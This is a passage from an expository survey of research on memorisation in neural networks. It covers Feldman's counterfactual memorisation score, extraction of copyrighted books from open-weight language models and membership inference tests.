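To estimate the structure in a trillion tokens, Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws instead of training new networks. With unlimited compute, their formula for the structural part is

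S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β),

where D is the number of tokens in the dataset, and D₀ and β describe how the loss falls as training data increase. Converted to bits, their constants give the following limits.

| One trillion tokens of | Structural part | Random part |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 90 billion bits | 2.7 trillion bits |
| Images, as 32 × 32 learned codes | 14 billion bits | 4.8 trillion bits |
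| Images, as 32 × 32 pixels | 5 billion bits | 3.3 trillion bits |

The 90 billion bits for language would fit in about 11 gigabytes. These figures come from the prequential method, so they are probably too high. They also depend on what counts as a token. Replacing an image's pixels with codes from another network nearly triples the structure per trillion tokens, perhaps because the codes leave out fine detail, so the model learns more about the content of the picture.

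The order of the data also affects how much structure and noise are measured. Finzi and colleagues wrote the same chess games in two ways, with the final board either after the moves or before them. Predicting the board from the moves is straightforward, but when the board comes first, the model has to infer how the game could have reached that position. The board-first order had more epiplexity and more time-bounded entropy at larger compute budgets. After further training, models that had learned from it were better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles.

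### Structure and performance on other tasks

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that more epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on a particular task, because the structure may be irrelevant to that task. Li (2026) built two artificial datasets to demonstrate this in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*. One had an elaborate background grammar but few clues for the task, and the other had a simpler background and many clues. Li's measure of structure ranked the first dataset higher in all three runs, but the second led to better task accuracy in two of them.

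However, Li measured structure by the lowest validation loss, not the area above the final loss. A low loss can mean that the data contain little noise, so the experiment doesn't directly test either epiplexity estimator. It does support the narrower point that the total amount of structure can be a poor guide to one task.

*PRECOCIAL* (2026) provides a more direct test, using programs that generate artificial training data. To estimate each program's epiplexity, a small network made a single pass over 40,000 new sequences from it. Programs with more epiplexity tended to produce better language models after further training on Wikipedia text, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between epiplexity and the models' test perplexity (a measure of prediction error). The final loss on the artificial data, which reflects the random part, had almost no correlation with test perplexity (−0.08). But epiplexity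 was less useful for choosing between similar programs. In two of three automated searches for better programs, the final program led to lower perplexity than an earlier program with more epiplexity.

*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), by other researchers, introduces methods that select or generate data during training according to how much the data add to estimated epiplexity. An older method, Adaptive Data Optimization, favours data on which the loss is falling quickly. Finzi and colleagues examined a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this older method on 125 billion tokens, and found that the selected data had more epiplexity than an ordinary sample. The model also did better on a set of seven tasks and predicted two other text collections more accurately.

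## What does a model lose when an example is left out of training?

Unlike epiplexity, counterfactual memorisation concerns single examples. It compares networks trained with an example to networks trained without it.

### Feldman's score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this comparison into a definition for classifiers. For an input xᵢ with training label yᵢ in a training set S, the memorisation score is

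mem(i) = Pr[network trained on S answers yᵢ] − Pr[network trained on S without example i answers yᵢ].

The probabilities are taken over the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. If networks trained on a photograph of a bobsled from an odd angle classify it as a bobsled 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 15% of the time, its score is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. An ordinary side view might score 0.99 − 0.97 = 0.02, because networks can learn to recognise it from other photographs. A bobsled photograph mislabelled "toaster" could score close to 1.

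The score, averaged over examples and possible training sets, equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy. By this rule, the small Inception network in the random-label experiment had an average score of about 0.14 when trained on CIFAR-10's true labels and about 0.90 when trained on random ones. Training and test accuracy are therefore enough to estimate total label memorisation, but finding which examples account for it requires retraining.

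### Thousands of image classifiers

Leaving out each example in turn takes far too much computation. Feldman and Zhang (2020) point out in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that, for a dataset of 50,000 examples, it would take millions of training runs to bring the standard error of every score below 0.1. They instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so that the same networks could be used to score every example. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 have trained on a given example and 1,200 have not, which keeps the standard error below 0.02.

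Training on subsets slightly changes what the score measures. The score now applies to a training set 70% of the full size, in which an unusual picture has fewer others like it. Larger subsets would reduce this difference but leave fewer networks trained without each example.

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 4,000 on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 on ImageNet. About 32% of ImageNet's training examples had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Removing all of these lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of examples at random lowered it by about 2.6. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training examples scored above 0.25. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, where the pictures vary little.

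Pictures with scores near 0 were typical of their class, and those near 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. The set contained many bad examples, yet it was more useful than a random set of the same size, probably because most randomly chosen pictures are easy ones that a network can do without.

Feldman and Zhang also used the same networks to measure how much one training picture helps with one test picture. On ImageNet, they found 1,641 pairs in which a memorised training picture raised accuracy on a test picture of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs included 1,462 different test pictures, of which 1,298 were helped this much by only one training picture. On CIFAR-100, removing the training pictures in such pairs cut accuracy on the 888 test pictures they had helped from 72% to 45%. That drop accounted for nearly all of the 2.5-point loss in overall accuracy.

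Some of this benefit comes from flaws in the test sets. When a training picture raised accuracy on a test picture by more than 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But in more than 80% of the pairs the effect was smaller, and most of these pairs showed similar scenes from separate sources.

### The long-tail argument

Feldman had predicted such pairs the year before. He divided each class into subpopulations, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so the distribution has a long tail. A network may be unable to label members of a rare subpopulation until it has been trained on at least one of them.

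Suppose 100 photographs in a training set of 10,000 are each the only example of their subpopulation. Fifty come from subpopulations that each make up one in 10,000 of all photographs, and the other fifty from subpopulations that each make up one in a billion. Memorising the labels of the first fifty can raise accuracy on new photographs by up to half a percentage point, while memorising the others gains almost nothing. But the two groups can't be told apart when each subpopulation appears only once, so memorising all 100 is the only way to be sure of the full gain.

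Feldman's theorem puts a price on failing to do so. In its simplest form,

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples the network gets wrong).

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in n examples. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, then

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹].

Feldman calculates this for n = 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law (the k-th most common is 1/k as frequent as the most common). About 17% of the examples are one-offs, and each one the network gets wrong adds at least 0.47/n to its error. A network that guessed their labels among ten classes would get nine in ten wrong, adding at least 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points. The lowest achievable error in this case is about 15%.

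The argument also holds for mislabelled examples as long as the label in the data is still the most likely one. With two classes and an 80% chance that a one-off example's label is right, memorising it is still the best choice, though the error added by ignoring it falls to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the earlier figure. When a wrong label appears in a common subpopulation, the other examples show the correct answer, and memorising the wrong label can do harm.

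The argument would fail if hardly any of the data came from subpopulations with a frequency near 1/n, because τ₁ would then be negligible. It would also fail if a rule predicted the labels of rare cases, because a network could learn the rule instead of memorising the cases, as it could with rare sums in addition. The argument also requires that memorising one example helps with others from the same subpopulation. Feldman shows that this holds for some simpler classifiers and argues that it probably holds for deep networks, and the pairs on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 are good evidence that it often does. The theorem concerns accuracy close to the best achievable, so a designer who accepts a few more errors can have less memorisation.

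Feldman argues that experiments with methods for preventing overfitting don't show that memorisation is unnecessary. Some of these methods make a network worse at fitting random labels without hurting its test accuracy. But nearly all the networks in those experiments still fitted the true training labels almost perfectly while scoring at most 78% on test data, so by the average-gap rule they were memorising a great deal.

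Differentially private training offers another test of the theory because it strictly limits the effect of any one example on the model. Feldman cites results in which a privately trained model reached 82.7% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 92.8% for an ordinary model. On handwritten digits, where the tail is short, the figures were 98% and 99.2%. The larger loss on house numbers fits the theory, although private training also adds random noise, which may cause some of the loss. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

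### Irrelevant details

A label is only a few bits long, but Brown and colleagues proved that for some tasks an accurate learner must also store much of the information in the training examples, including details irrelevant to the answer.

One task is to sort strings of bits into clusters. Strings in the same cluster share fixed values at a small, randomly chosen set of positions, and their other bits are random. Suppose each string has 10,000 bits, each cluster fixes about 450 positions, and the training set contains one string from each of 1,000 clusters. A new string agrees with the training string from its own cluster at about 5,225 positions. It agrees with each of the others at about 5,000, with a standard deviation of about 50. A learner that stores all the training strings and picks the closest match can find the right cluster about nine times in ten.

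Storing the 450 fixed positions would be enough, but the learner can't tell from a single string which positions are fixed. If it stores a random half of the positions, it finds the right cluster only about half the time. So it has to store thousands of random bits that are irrelevant to the task.

The theorem holds for every way of compressing the strings. For n examples of d bits each, any learner whose error is within a small constant of the best possible must store a number of bits proportional to n × d, even after subtracting the model's information about the true distribution.

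Brown and colleagues designed another task to resemble next-word prediction. Each source has its own random string, and the training examples are noisy copies of the start of that string. The learner must predict the next bit after a new opening of any length, so any part of the string may be needed. With 1,000-bit strings and no noise, a learner whose error is within one percentage point of the lowest possible must store at least 430 bits of an example that averages about 500 bits. With noise, some of the stored bits are copying errors.

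The proofs assume that the clusters or sources are independent and that the learner doesn't know their details in advance. They also require many clusters or sources to have exactly one training example. If n examples come from n equally common clusters, about 37% of the examples are the only one from their cluster, but with enough extra data, no such examples remain. Brown and colleagues expect weaker results to hold without independence, provided that examples mix useful and useless details and the learner can't tell which are which. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear whether these theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

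How quickly extra data removes the need to memorise depends on the task. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, proved that for clusters with a bell-shaped distribution, the required number of bits falls roughly in proportion to the number of examples per cluster, so four examples reduce it to about a quarter. In the bit-string task, each additional example reduces it by a factor of about four, so four examples reduce it to about a sixty-fourth. This decline is faster because a coin-toss position has the same value in all four strings only one time in eight, so the fixed positions soon become easy to identify.

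A theorem about stored information doesn't guarantee that anyone can extract it. But in tests on small classifiers trained on artificial clusters, Brown and colleagues recovered on average more than 97% of the bits in the one-off examples.

### Documents in language models

In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues applied Feldman's score to text. They replaced the probability of the right label with the share of a document's tokens for which the model's top guess is correct. For each of three collections (news, general web pages and Wikipedia), they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of some 2 million documents. About 100 models had trained on any given document, and about 300 had not.

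The models for the news collection correctly predicted 47.6% of tokens in their training articles and 31.1% in new ones, so the average score was about 0.165. Scores were highest for unusual text, such as tables, passages in capitals and pages in several languages, followed by reports of specific events. Some of the hardest text had low scores because even the models trained on it couldn't predict it.

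The models made 60 passes through their data and began to overfit after about five. Large language models usually make far fewer passes, so they probably memorise less of a typical document than these scores suggest.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for training articles that improved accuracy on particular test articles. The strongest effects were between almost identical texts. For example, training on one report about a book by Pope Benedict XVI raised accuracy on a nearly word-for-word copy from another website by 12 percentage points. These results support the long-tail argument less strongly than the image pairs do, because accuracy on a near-copy is weak evidence of accuracy on new material. Zhang and colleagues suspect that more capable models would also show such effects between documents that share information but no wording.

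### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicates lower the score, as they did for the stock-option notices. Suppose a model predicts 90% of a document's tokens if it trained on at least one copy, and 30% if it trained on none. The table gives the score of one copy, which depends on how many other copies exist and on the share of the data each model trains on.

| Other copies in the data | Models train on a random 25% | Models train on a random 70% | Models train on everything but this copy |
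|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0 |

A model trained on the full dataset would predict the document equally well in every row. About 38,000 articles in the news collection had near-duplicates, and their scores tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose (correlation −0.39). A publisher whose article appears on twenty websites therefore can't take reassurance from a low score.

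An experimenter could leave out all the copies together, but would have to decide whether to include only exact copies, rewritten versions as well, or every page that states the same fact. Liu and colleagues found that a model could still complete some passages after they were deleted from its training data. One was a list of American presidents with their terms of office, which a model can learn from many other pages. If the experimenter removed all of those pages too, the drop in accuracy would measure what the model had learned about presidents in general.

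### Noise and cost

Two training runs on identical data produce different networks, so the effect of leaving out an example has to be averaged over many networks. For the bobsled photograph, the average difference is 0.80, but comparing one network that trained on it with one that didn't would give a difference of 1 about 81% of the time and 0 most of the rest. To see how many models they needed, Zhang and colleagues ranked documents using separate groups of models. Rankings from small groups disagreed considerably, but those from groups of 96 models nearly agreed.

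Nobody can train a leading language model 96 times for this purpose, and shortcuts can fail badly. Feldman and Zhang tried retraining only the last layer of an image classifier, which was 720 times faster. The number of CIFAR-100 examples scoring above 0.25 dropped from 18,099 to 38. This happened because the rest of the network had already trained on every picture, including those left out when the last layer was retrained.

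*TRAP* (2026) describes a design that needs less compute. It uses two models, each trained on a different half of the data, so only one of them is trained on any given passage. The difference between them is correct on average. Each passage gets only one comparison, so its result is noisy, but an average over thousands of passages can be precise. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) instead combines many experiments in one training run. One of them repeated the deletion test by Liu and colleagues with 1,000 memorised sequences.

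### Inserting text on purpose

For the Hubble models, Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each book passage, biography or test question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training data. They first deleted 7,540 documents that matched the chosen texts, which removed many hidden duplicates. Because the number of copies was random, the texts with zero copies are a fair comparison for the rest. One model is therefore enough to estimate the average effect of each number of copies, though not the score of a particular passage.

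Models with 8 billion parameters memorised texts after fewer copies than models with 1 billion. Models memorised less from the same number of copies when the training data contained 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. If all the copies appeared in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them, but if they all appeared in the last quarter, it memorised more than when they were spread throughout. The effect of including a text therefore depends on the model and how it is trained, not only on the text.

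The results also depended on the test. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage in the training data measurably lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's loss on that passage, but the effect on word-for-word reproduction appeared only at 16 copies.

Test questions separated memorisation from generalisation most clearly. On three standard tests, training on a single copy of a question was enough to raise accuracy on the questions included, but accuracy on other questions from the same tests mostly did not improve. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, models did worse on reformatted versions of questions they had trained on than on questions they had never seen.

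Wei and colleagues also trained models on many paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies. These models could still supply personal details. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the larger of them was more accurate than the model trained on exact copies, at least for heavily repeated biographies. So a model can memorise the content of a text without memorising its wording.

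### Code that behaves the same

Computer code allows a precise test of this, because a program can run two functions on the same inputs and compare the results. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) gave models the first line of a function from their training data and the code before it, and let them write the rest. The researchers chose functions with logic that an owner might want to protect, such as business rules. An AI coding agent then built a test environment for each function and compared the outputs of the original and the model's version on about ten inputs.

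A function counted as functionally memorised if the model's version matched the original's behaviour on at least 80% of the inputs, its text differed substantially from the original, and a reference model that had not trained on the function failed the same test. For OLMo-3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, between 1.0% and 3.4% of functions qualified, depending on the dataset and programming language. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the range was 0.7% to 2.8%. In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The model wrote a completely restructured function that gave the same output for 80% of the inputs, while the reference model's version matched on none.

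Comparing text alone failed to flag 92.2% of the functions whose behaviour OLMo-3-32B reproduced, because their wording was too different. Of the functions whose text did match closely, 66.9% did not behave the same way.

Retraining a model of this size without each function was infeasible, so the reference was an earlier copy of the same model, saved before the last stages of training. Those stages included far more than the functions under study, so Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent memorisation could be a general improvement in coding. The reference had also been trained on some of the code, because one of the two data sources was used in earlier training. This overlap would hide memorisation.

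In their analysis of duplicates in the Python data, the functionally memorised functions had on average 83 others with similar meaning but different wording, compared with 14 for ordinary functions. Leaving out just one function and retraining might therefore have made little difference. The comparison with an earlier copy removes all the variants at once, so a positive result may reflect a pattern common to dozens of programs, which is closer to generalisation. Fixed values for particular cities are harder to explain that way, unless the variants contain them too.

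### Image generators

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. There is no correct label to check its output against, so *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Sule, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines counterfactual memorisation as the average increase in the log probability of generating an image when that image is included in the training set rather than left out. With logarithms to base 2, this is the average number of bits that training on the image saves in describing it.

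These probabilities take a lot of computation to calculate, so Sule and colleagues used the difference in training loss instead. Retraining separately without each image would also have taken too much computation, so they took models trained on 128 and 1,024 small ImageNet pictures, removed the ten most memorised pictures from each set together, and trained again. Early in training, the loss on those ten pictures fell much further in the models that had trained on them. The gap then levelled off, then widened again as nearly all of the generated images became copies of training pictures.

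Removing ten pictures at once gives only an approximate score for each, because similar pictures among the ten are removed together. The ten were also the most memorised pictures in very small training sets, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about an ordinary picture among the millions used to train a commercial image generator.

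## What do word-for-word reproduction and membership tests prove?

Few people can retrain a large model without a particular passage, so researchers use tests that don't require retraining. They run these tests on open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can run because the developers have published the weights. An extraction test checks whether a model reproduces a passage from its training data. A membership inference test uses the model's behaviour, usually its loss on a passage, to judge whether that passage was in the training data.

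### The extraction test

Researchers usually run the extraction test on a base model, which continues text and has had no further training as a chatbot. They split 100 tokens from the training data into a prefix and a suffix of 50 tokens each. They then give the model the prefix and compare its continuation with the suffix.

The simplest extraction test uses greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step. The model then gives the same continuation every time, and the passage counts as extracted only if that continuation matches the suffix exactly. But in ordinary use, a model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so one prefix can lead to many continuations.

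Another version of the test therefore calculates the probability that the model produces the suffix by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If the geometric mean of these probabilities is 0.98, a 50-token suffix has a probability of 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, and the model produces it about once in three attempts. If the mean is 0.90, the probability is about 0.005, or once in 200 attempts. The corresponding codelengths are 1.5 and 7.6 bits. A single pass over the passage gives the probability of every token, so calculating these figures doesn't require repeated attempts.

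The two versions can give different results. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama 1 13B a prefix from *The Great Gatsby*. The greedy continuation ended with an ellipsis where the book has a full stop, so the passage failed the greedy test. But the exact wording had a probability of 0.143, almost as high as the greedy continuation's 0.148, so the model would produce it about one time in seven.

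### Two hundred books

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) calculated such probabilities throughout 200 books for 14 models. The books came from Books3, an unauthorised collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta and others have used for training. The researchers picked 100 at random and chose the rest to include books by authors who were suing Meta, along with popular and obscure titles.

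They tested a new 100-token window every 10 characters and counted a suffix as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters in at least one extracted suffix. The table shows how coverage changes at higher thresholds for two of the books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta.

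| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

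At the 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B covered about 96.3% of *Harry Potter*, but only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3 passed the test. The gap is partly due to the different measures, since a character counts as covered if any one of roughly twenty overlapping suffixes passes, which usually makes coverage higher than the share of passages that pass. Even so, most models had memorised little of most books by this test, and an average over the whole collection does not show the exceptions.

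Models of similar size also differed a great deal. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B.

High coverage doesn't guarantee that a model can generate a whole book continuously, since the test supplies 50 tokens of the real text each time. The researchers tested this with *Harry Potter* by giving Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of the opening chapter and letting it continue from its own output. It tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so they supplied the next chapter heading each time. The model produced a nearly exact copy of the book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

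Low coverage is weaker evidence than high coverage of how much a model has memorised. Llama 3.1 70B covered about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when tested with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. The weights were the same in both tests, so the test with shorter prefixes missed most of the text that the other found.

Courts have not settled whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it in the legal sense. Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* that a German court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics, a British court reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator, and American courts have not yet decided.

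### Near-copies

A continuation that differs from the suffix by one comma fails an exact test. Cooper and colleagues (2026) also accepted any continuation that could be turned into the suffix by inserting, deleting or replacing at most five tokens.

Including near-copies makes the probability much harder to calculate, because one has to add up the probabilities of all the acceptable continuations. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing just two tokens of a 50-token suffix gives more than a trillion possibilities. Running the model repeatedly and counting the near-copies could take about 100,000 attempts per passage. The researchers instead used beam search, which kept the 20 most likely partial continuations at each step, and added up the probabilities of the near-copies it found. The sum is a lower limit because the search can miss some. For the *Gatsby* passage it was 0.716, five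 times the probability of the exact wording.

They also tested 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B. These are the shares that counted as extracted:

| Test | Exact copies only | Exact and near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy continuation | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The strictest test therefore found less than a quarter as many passages as the loosest. On Wikipedia text written after the model's training data ended, the rates stayed close to zero, so the looser matching did not cause many false alarms.

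Accepting near-copies raised the count more for larger models, adding 76 passages from *The Great Gatsby* for Llama 2 7B and 1,606 for Llama 2 70B. For 1,289 of those 1,606, the exact wording had a probability of zero. This can happen because the test allows only the model's 40 most likely tokens at each step, so a single token outside that set rules out the whole suffix. Some near-copies differed only by a space after a dash. A limit of five token edits still excludes thorough rewording, such as the restructured versions of memorised functions that code models can produce.

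### The same test on unseen text

A model can sometimes continue a passage correctly because the passage is predictable. Testing the model on comparable text from outside its training data shows how often this happens. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after the training cutoff. They prompted the model with a 50-token prefix from each passage and used greedy decoding.

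| Suffix length | Training passages reproduced | Rate for unseen passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction with 10-token suffixes, but very little with 50-token suffixes. The 0.04% came from a single passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

The unseen passages can also set the threshold for a test based on probabilities. With 5,000 unseen passages and an accepted false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the fifth-highest probability among them, and a training passage counts as memorised only if it scores higher. At that rate, about 2.6% of the training passages counted as memorised in the 50-token test and 1.1% in the 10-token test, after subtracting the expected false alarms. Models reproduce short suffixes more often than long ones, but reproducing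 a short suffix is weaker evidence of memorisation.

For whole books, the researchers compared each book with a later one by the same author. They counted a passage as memorised if its probability exceeded a threshold, which was the highest probability of any passage in the later book after quotations from older texts were removed. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*. But the thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, and only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to be reproduced word for word within 100,000 attempts. The researchers propose calling a passage "extractably memorised" only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and can also be produced in a realistic number of attempts. A single control book is a weaker standard than thousands of random passages because it can't be used to estimate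 a false-alarm rate.

The control doesn't show where a model learned a passage. In the study of 200 books, Cooper and colleagues also tested Phi 4, a model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. It reproduced parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but those parts were quotations from sources that appear on many websites, such as the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

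A model can assemble a passage that no training document contains in full. Liu and colleagues made many copies of a recent text, each with about half its tokens replaced at random, and trained several models further on them. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, then completed the original word for word. It had still learned the text from its training data, because the altered copies together contained all of it. Successful extraction can therefore be strong evidence that the weights hold information about a passage, but it doesn't prove that any one document contained that exact passage.

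Morris and colleagues found that when the training set was large enough, extraction gave no evidence of memorisation on average. They trained models on deduplicated web text and prompted them with the first 32 tokens of each 64-token passage. With very small training sets, the models completed every training passage. As the training sets grew, the completion rate fell until it almost exactly matched the rate for 10,000 unseen passages. They concluded that all the remaining extraction was due to generalisation.

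Cooper and colleagues argue that that conclusion is too strong, because the unseen passages may have had near-duplicates in the training data and another extraction method might succeed where this one failed. Equal averages can also hide a few memorised passages. In one experiment by Morris and colleagues, a 20-million-parameter model had trained on more text than it could store, yet it could reproduce an entire Japanese passage from a single token. The matching rates do show that a raw extraction rate can be entirely consistent with generalisation, so extraction tests need a control.

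### Judging membership from the loss

Training on a passage usually lowers the model's loss on it. The simplest membership inference test sets a cutoff and flags any passage with a lower loss as training data. Morris and colleagues measured the test's success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged passages that really were in the training data) with recall (the share of training passages that the test flags). If a test flags 80 of 100 training passages and 20 of 100 unseen ones, precision and recall are both 0.8, and so is the F1 score. Flagging half of each group at random gives an F1 score of 0.5.

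The test gets harder as the training set grows, because the model can store less about each passage. Morris and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and used it to choose training-set sizes that should give scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 for two larger models. They then trained the models and ran the test. The third column below divides each model's capacity, at 3.6 bits per parameter, by the number of training passages.

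| Parameters | Training passages | Capacity per passage | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 170.7 million | 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.546 |
| 1.5 billion | 76.8 million | 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.711 |
| 1.5 billion | 18.9 million | 297 bits | 0.95 | 0.959 |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.534 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.657 |
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 297 bits | 0.95 | 0.980 |

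The predictions were accurate at the high and low ends but were off by 4 and 9 percentage points in the middle, where the curve is steepest. The general pattern still held for a model twelve times larger. F1 is a poor guide near the bottom of the scale, since a test that flagged every passage would score 0.67.

A large language model, such as the 8-billion-parameter one considered earlier, can store less than one bit per passage. Morris and colleagues predict that the loss test will do no better than guessing on models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, a group they take to include all contemporary language models.

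This fits the earlier results of Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* They tried several membership tests on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and found that most barely beat guessing. They attributed this to large training sets, few passes through the data and the lack of a clear boundary between seen and unseen text. The boundary is unclear because a new article may share most of its phrases with old ones.

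Duan and colleagues also found that some tests had appeared to work because the unseen passages came from a later period than the training passages, so a test could succeed just by distinguishing newer text from older text. The Wikipedia control for OLMo 2 may have the same weakness, because its unseen articles are all from 2024. If newer articles are harder to predict, the control makes memorisation look more common than it is. Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain most of the 50-token matches, but randomly withholding passages before training would be a better control.

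### Membership tests with reference models

A passage can also have a low loss because it is easy to predict. Stronger tests correct for this by training some reference models with the passage and others without it, then checking which group the tested model resembles.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters to see how well membership tests could work. Most of their tests used 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of the passages. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the test scores a random training passage higher than a random unseen one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

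When the models made one pass through a typical amount of text for their size, AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Guessing would score 0.5, so the weights must hold some information about which passages were in the training data. The test was more successful with more repetition. For a model with 140 million parameters, AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. A test with reference models can detect traces that a simple loss cutoff misses, but few people could afford to train 128 copies of a commercial model.

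These results would be weak evidence about any one passage. Of the 1,000 passages that the test ranked as most likely to be in the training data, 713 had been there and 287 had not. The proportion of correct results was this high partly because half of all the passages in the experiment were training passages. If only one in a hundred had been, then at the same error rates only about 2.4% of the flagged passages would have come from the training data.

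Success at membership inference did not mean that the text could be extracted. Hayes and colleagues calculated how likely the model was to produce each of the 713 correctly identified passages, using a 50-token prefix and suffix. Even the easiest would take about 230,000 attempts to produce with 90% probability. Training had changed the model's predictions enough to reveal that many of these passages were in the training data, but the model was still very unlikely to reproduce them word for word.

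### Memorised passages behind a failed test

An F1 score or an AUC describes a whole set of passages, so it can be close to chance even when the model has memorised some of them. Suppose a model can recite 1,000 of its million training passages in full and has stored nothing about the rest. The memorised passages always score higher than unseen ones, and the others do so half the time. The AUC is then 0.5005, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

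Something similar happens in a real model, Llama 3.1 70B, which can reproduce *Harry Potter* almost in full. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or more than 200 per parameter, which is well into the range where Morris and colleagues expect the loss test to fail on the average passage. This is compatible with their forecast because text from a famous book can appear many times in web data, while the forecast comes from deduplicated text in which each passage appears once.

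## When does a network in training memorise, and when does it generalise?

The order in which networks memorise and generalise varies. Image classifiers tend to learn general patterns first and exceptions later, whereas small networks trained on arithmetic can store every training answer long before they learn the rule. A test on a finished language model can show that it stored a passage, but not whether it did so before or after learning the patterns of the language.

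### Simple patterns before noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) extended the random-label experiment by tracking networks during training. They gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples from the MNIST digits and the CIFAR-10 photographs. Accuracy on unseen images peaked while the network was still getting many of its training labels wrong, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. Ending training at the peak, a practice known as early stopping, would have left a network that had learned most of the pattern while memorising few of the random labels.

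They also trained a network on real images 100 times, each time from a different random starting point and for a single epoch (one pass through the training data). The network classified many images correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time. When they replaced the images with random noise, the examples differed in difficulty no more than chance would explain. Real images therefore share patterns that a network learns within one epoch, and some images fit those patterns better than others.

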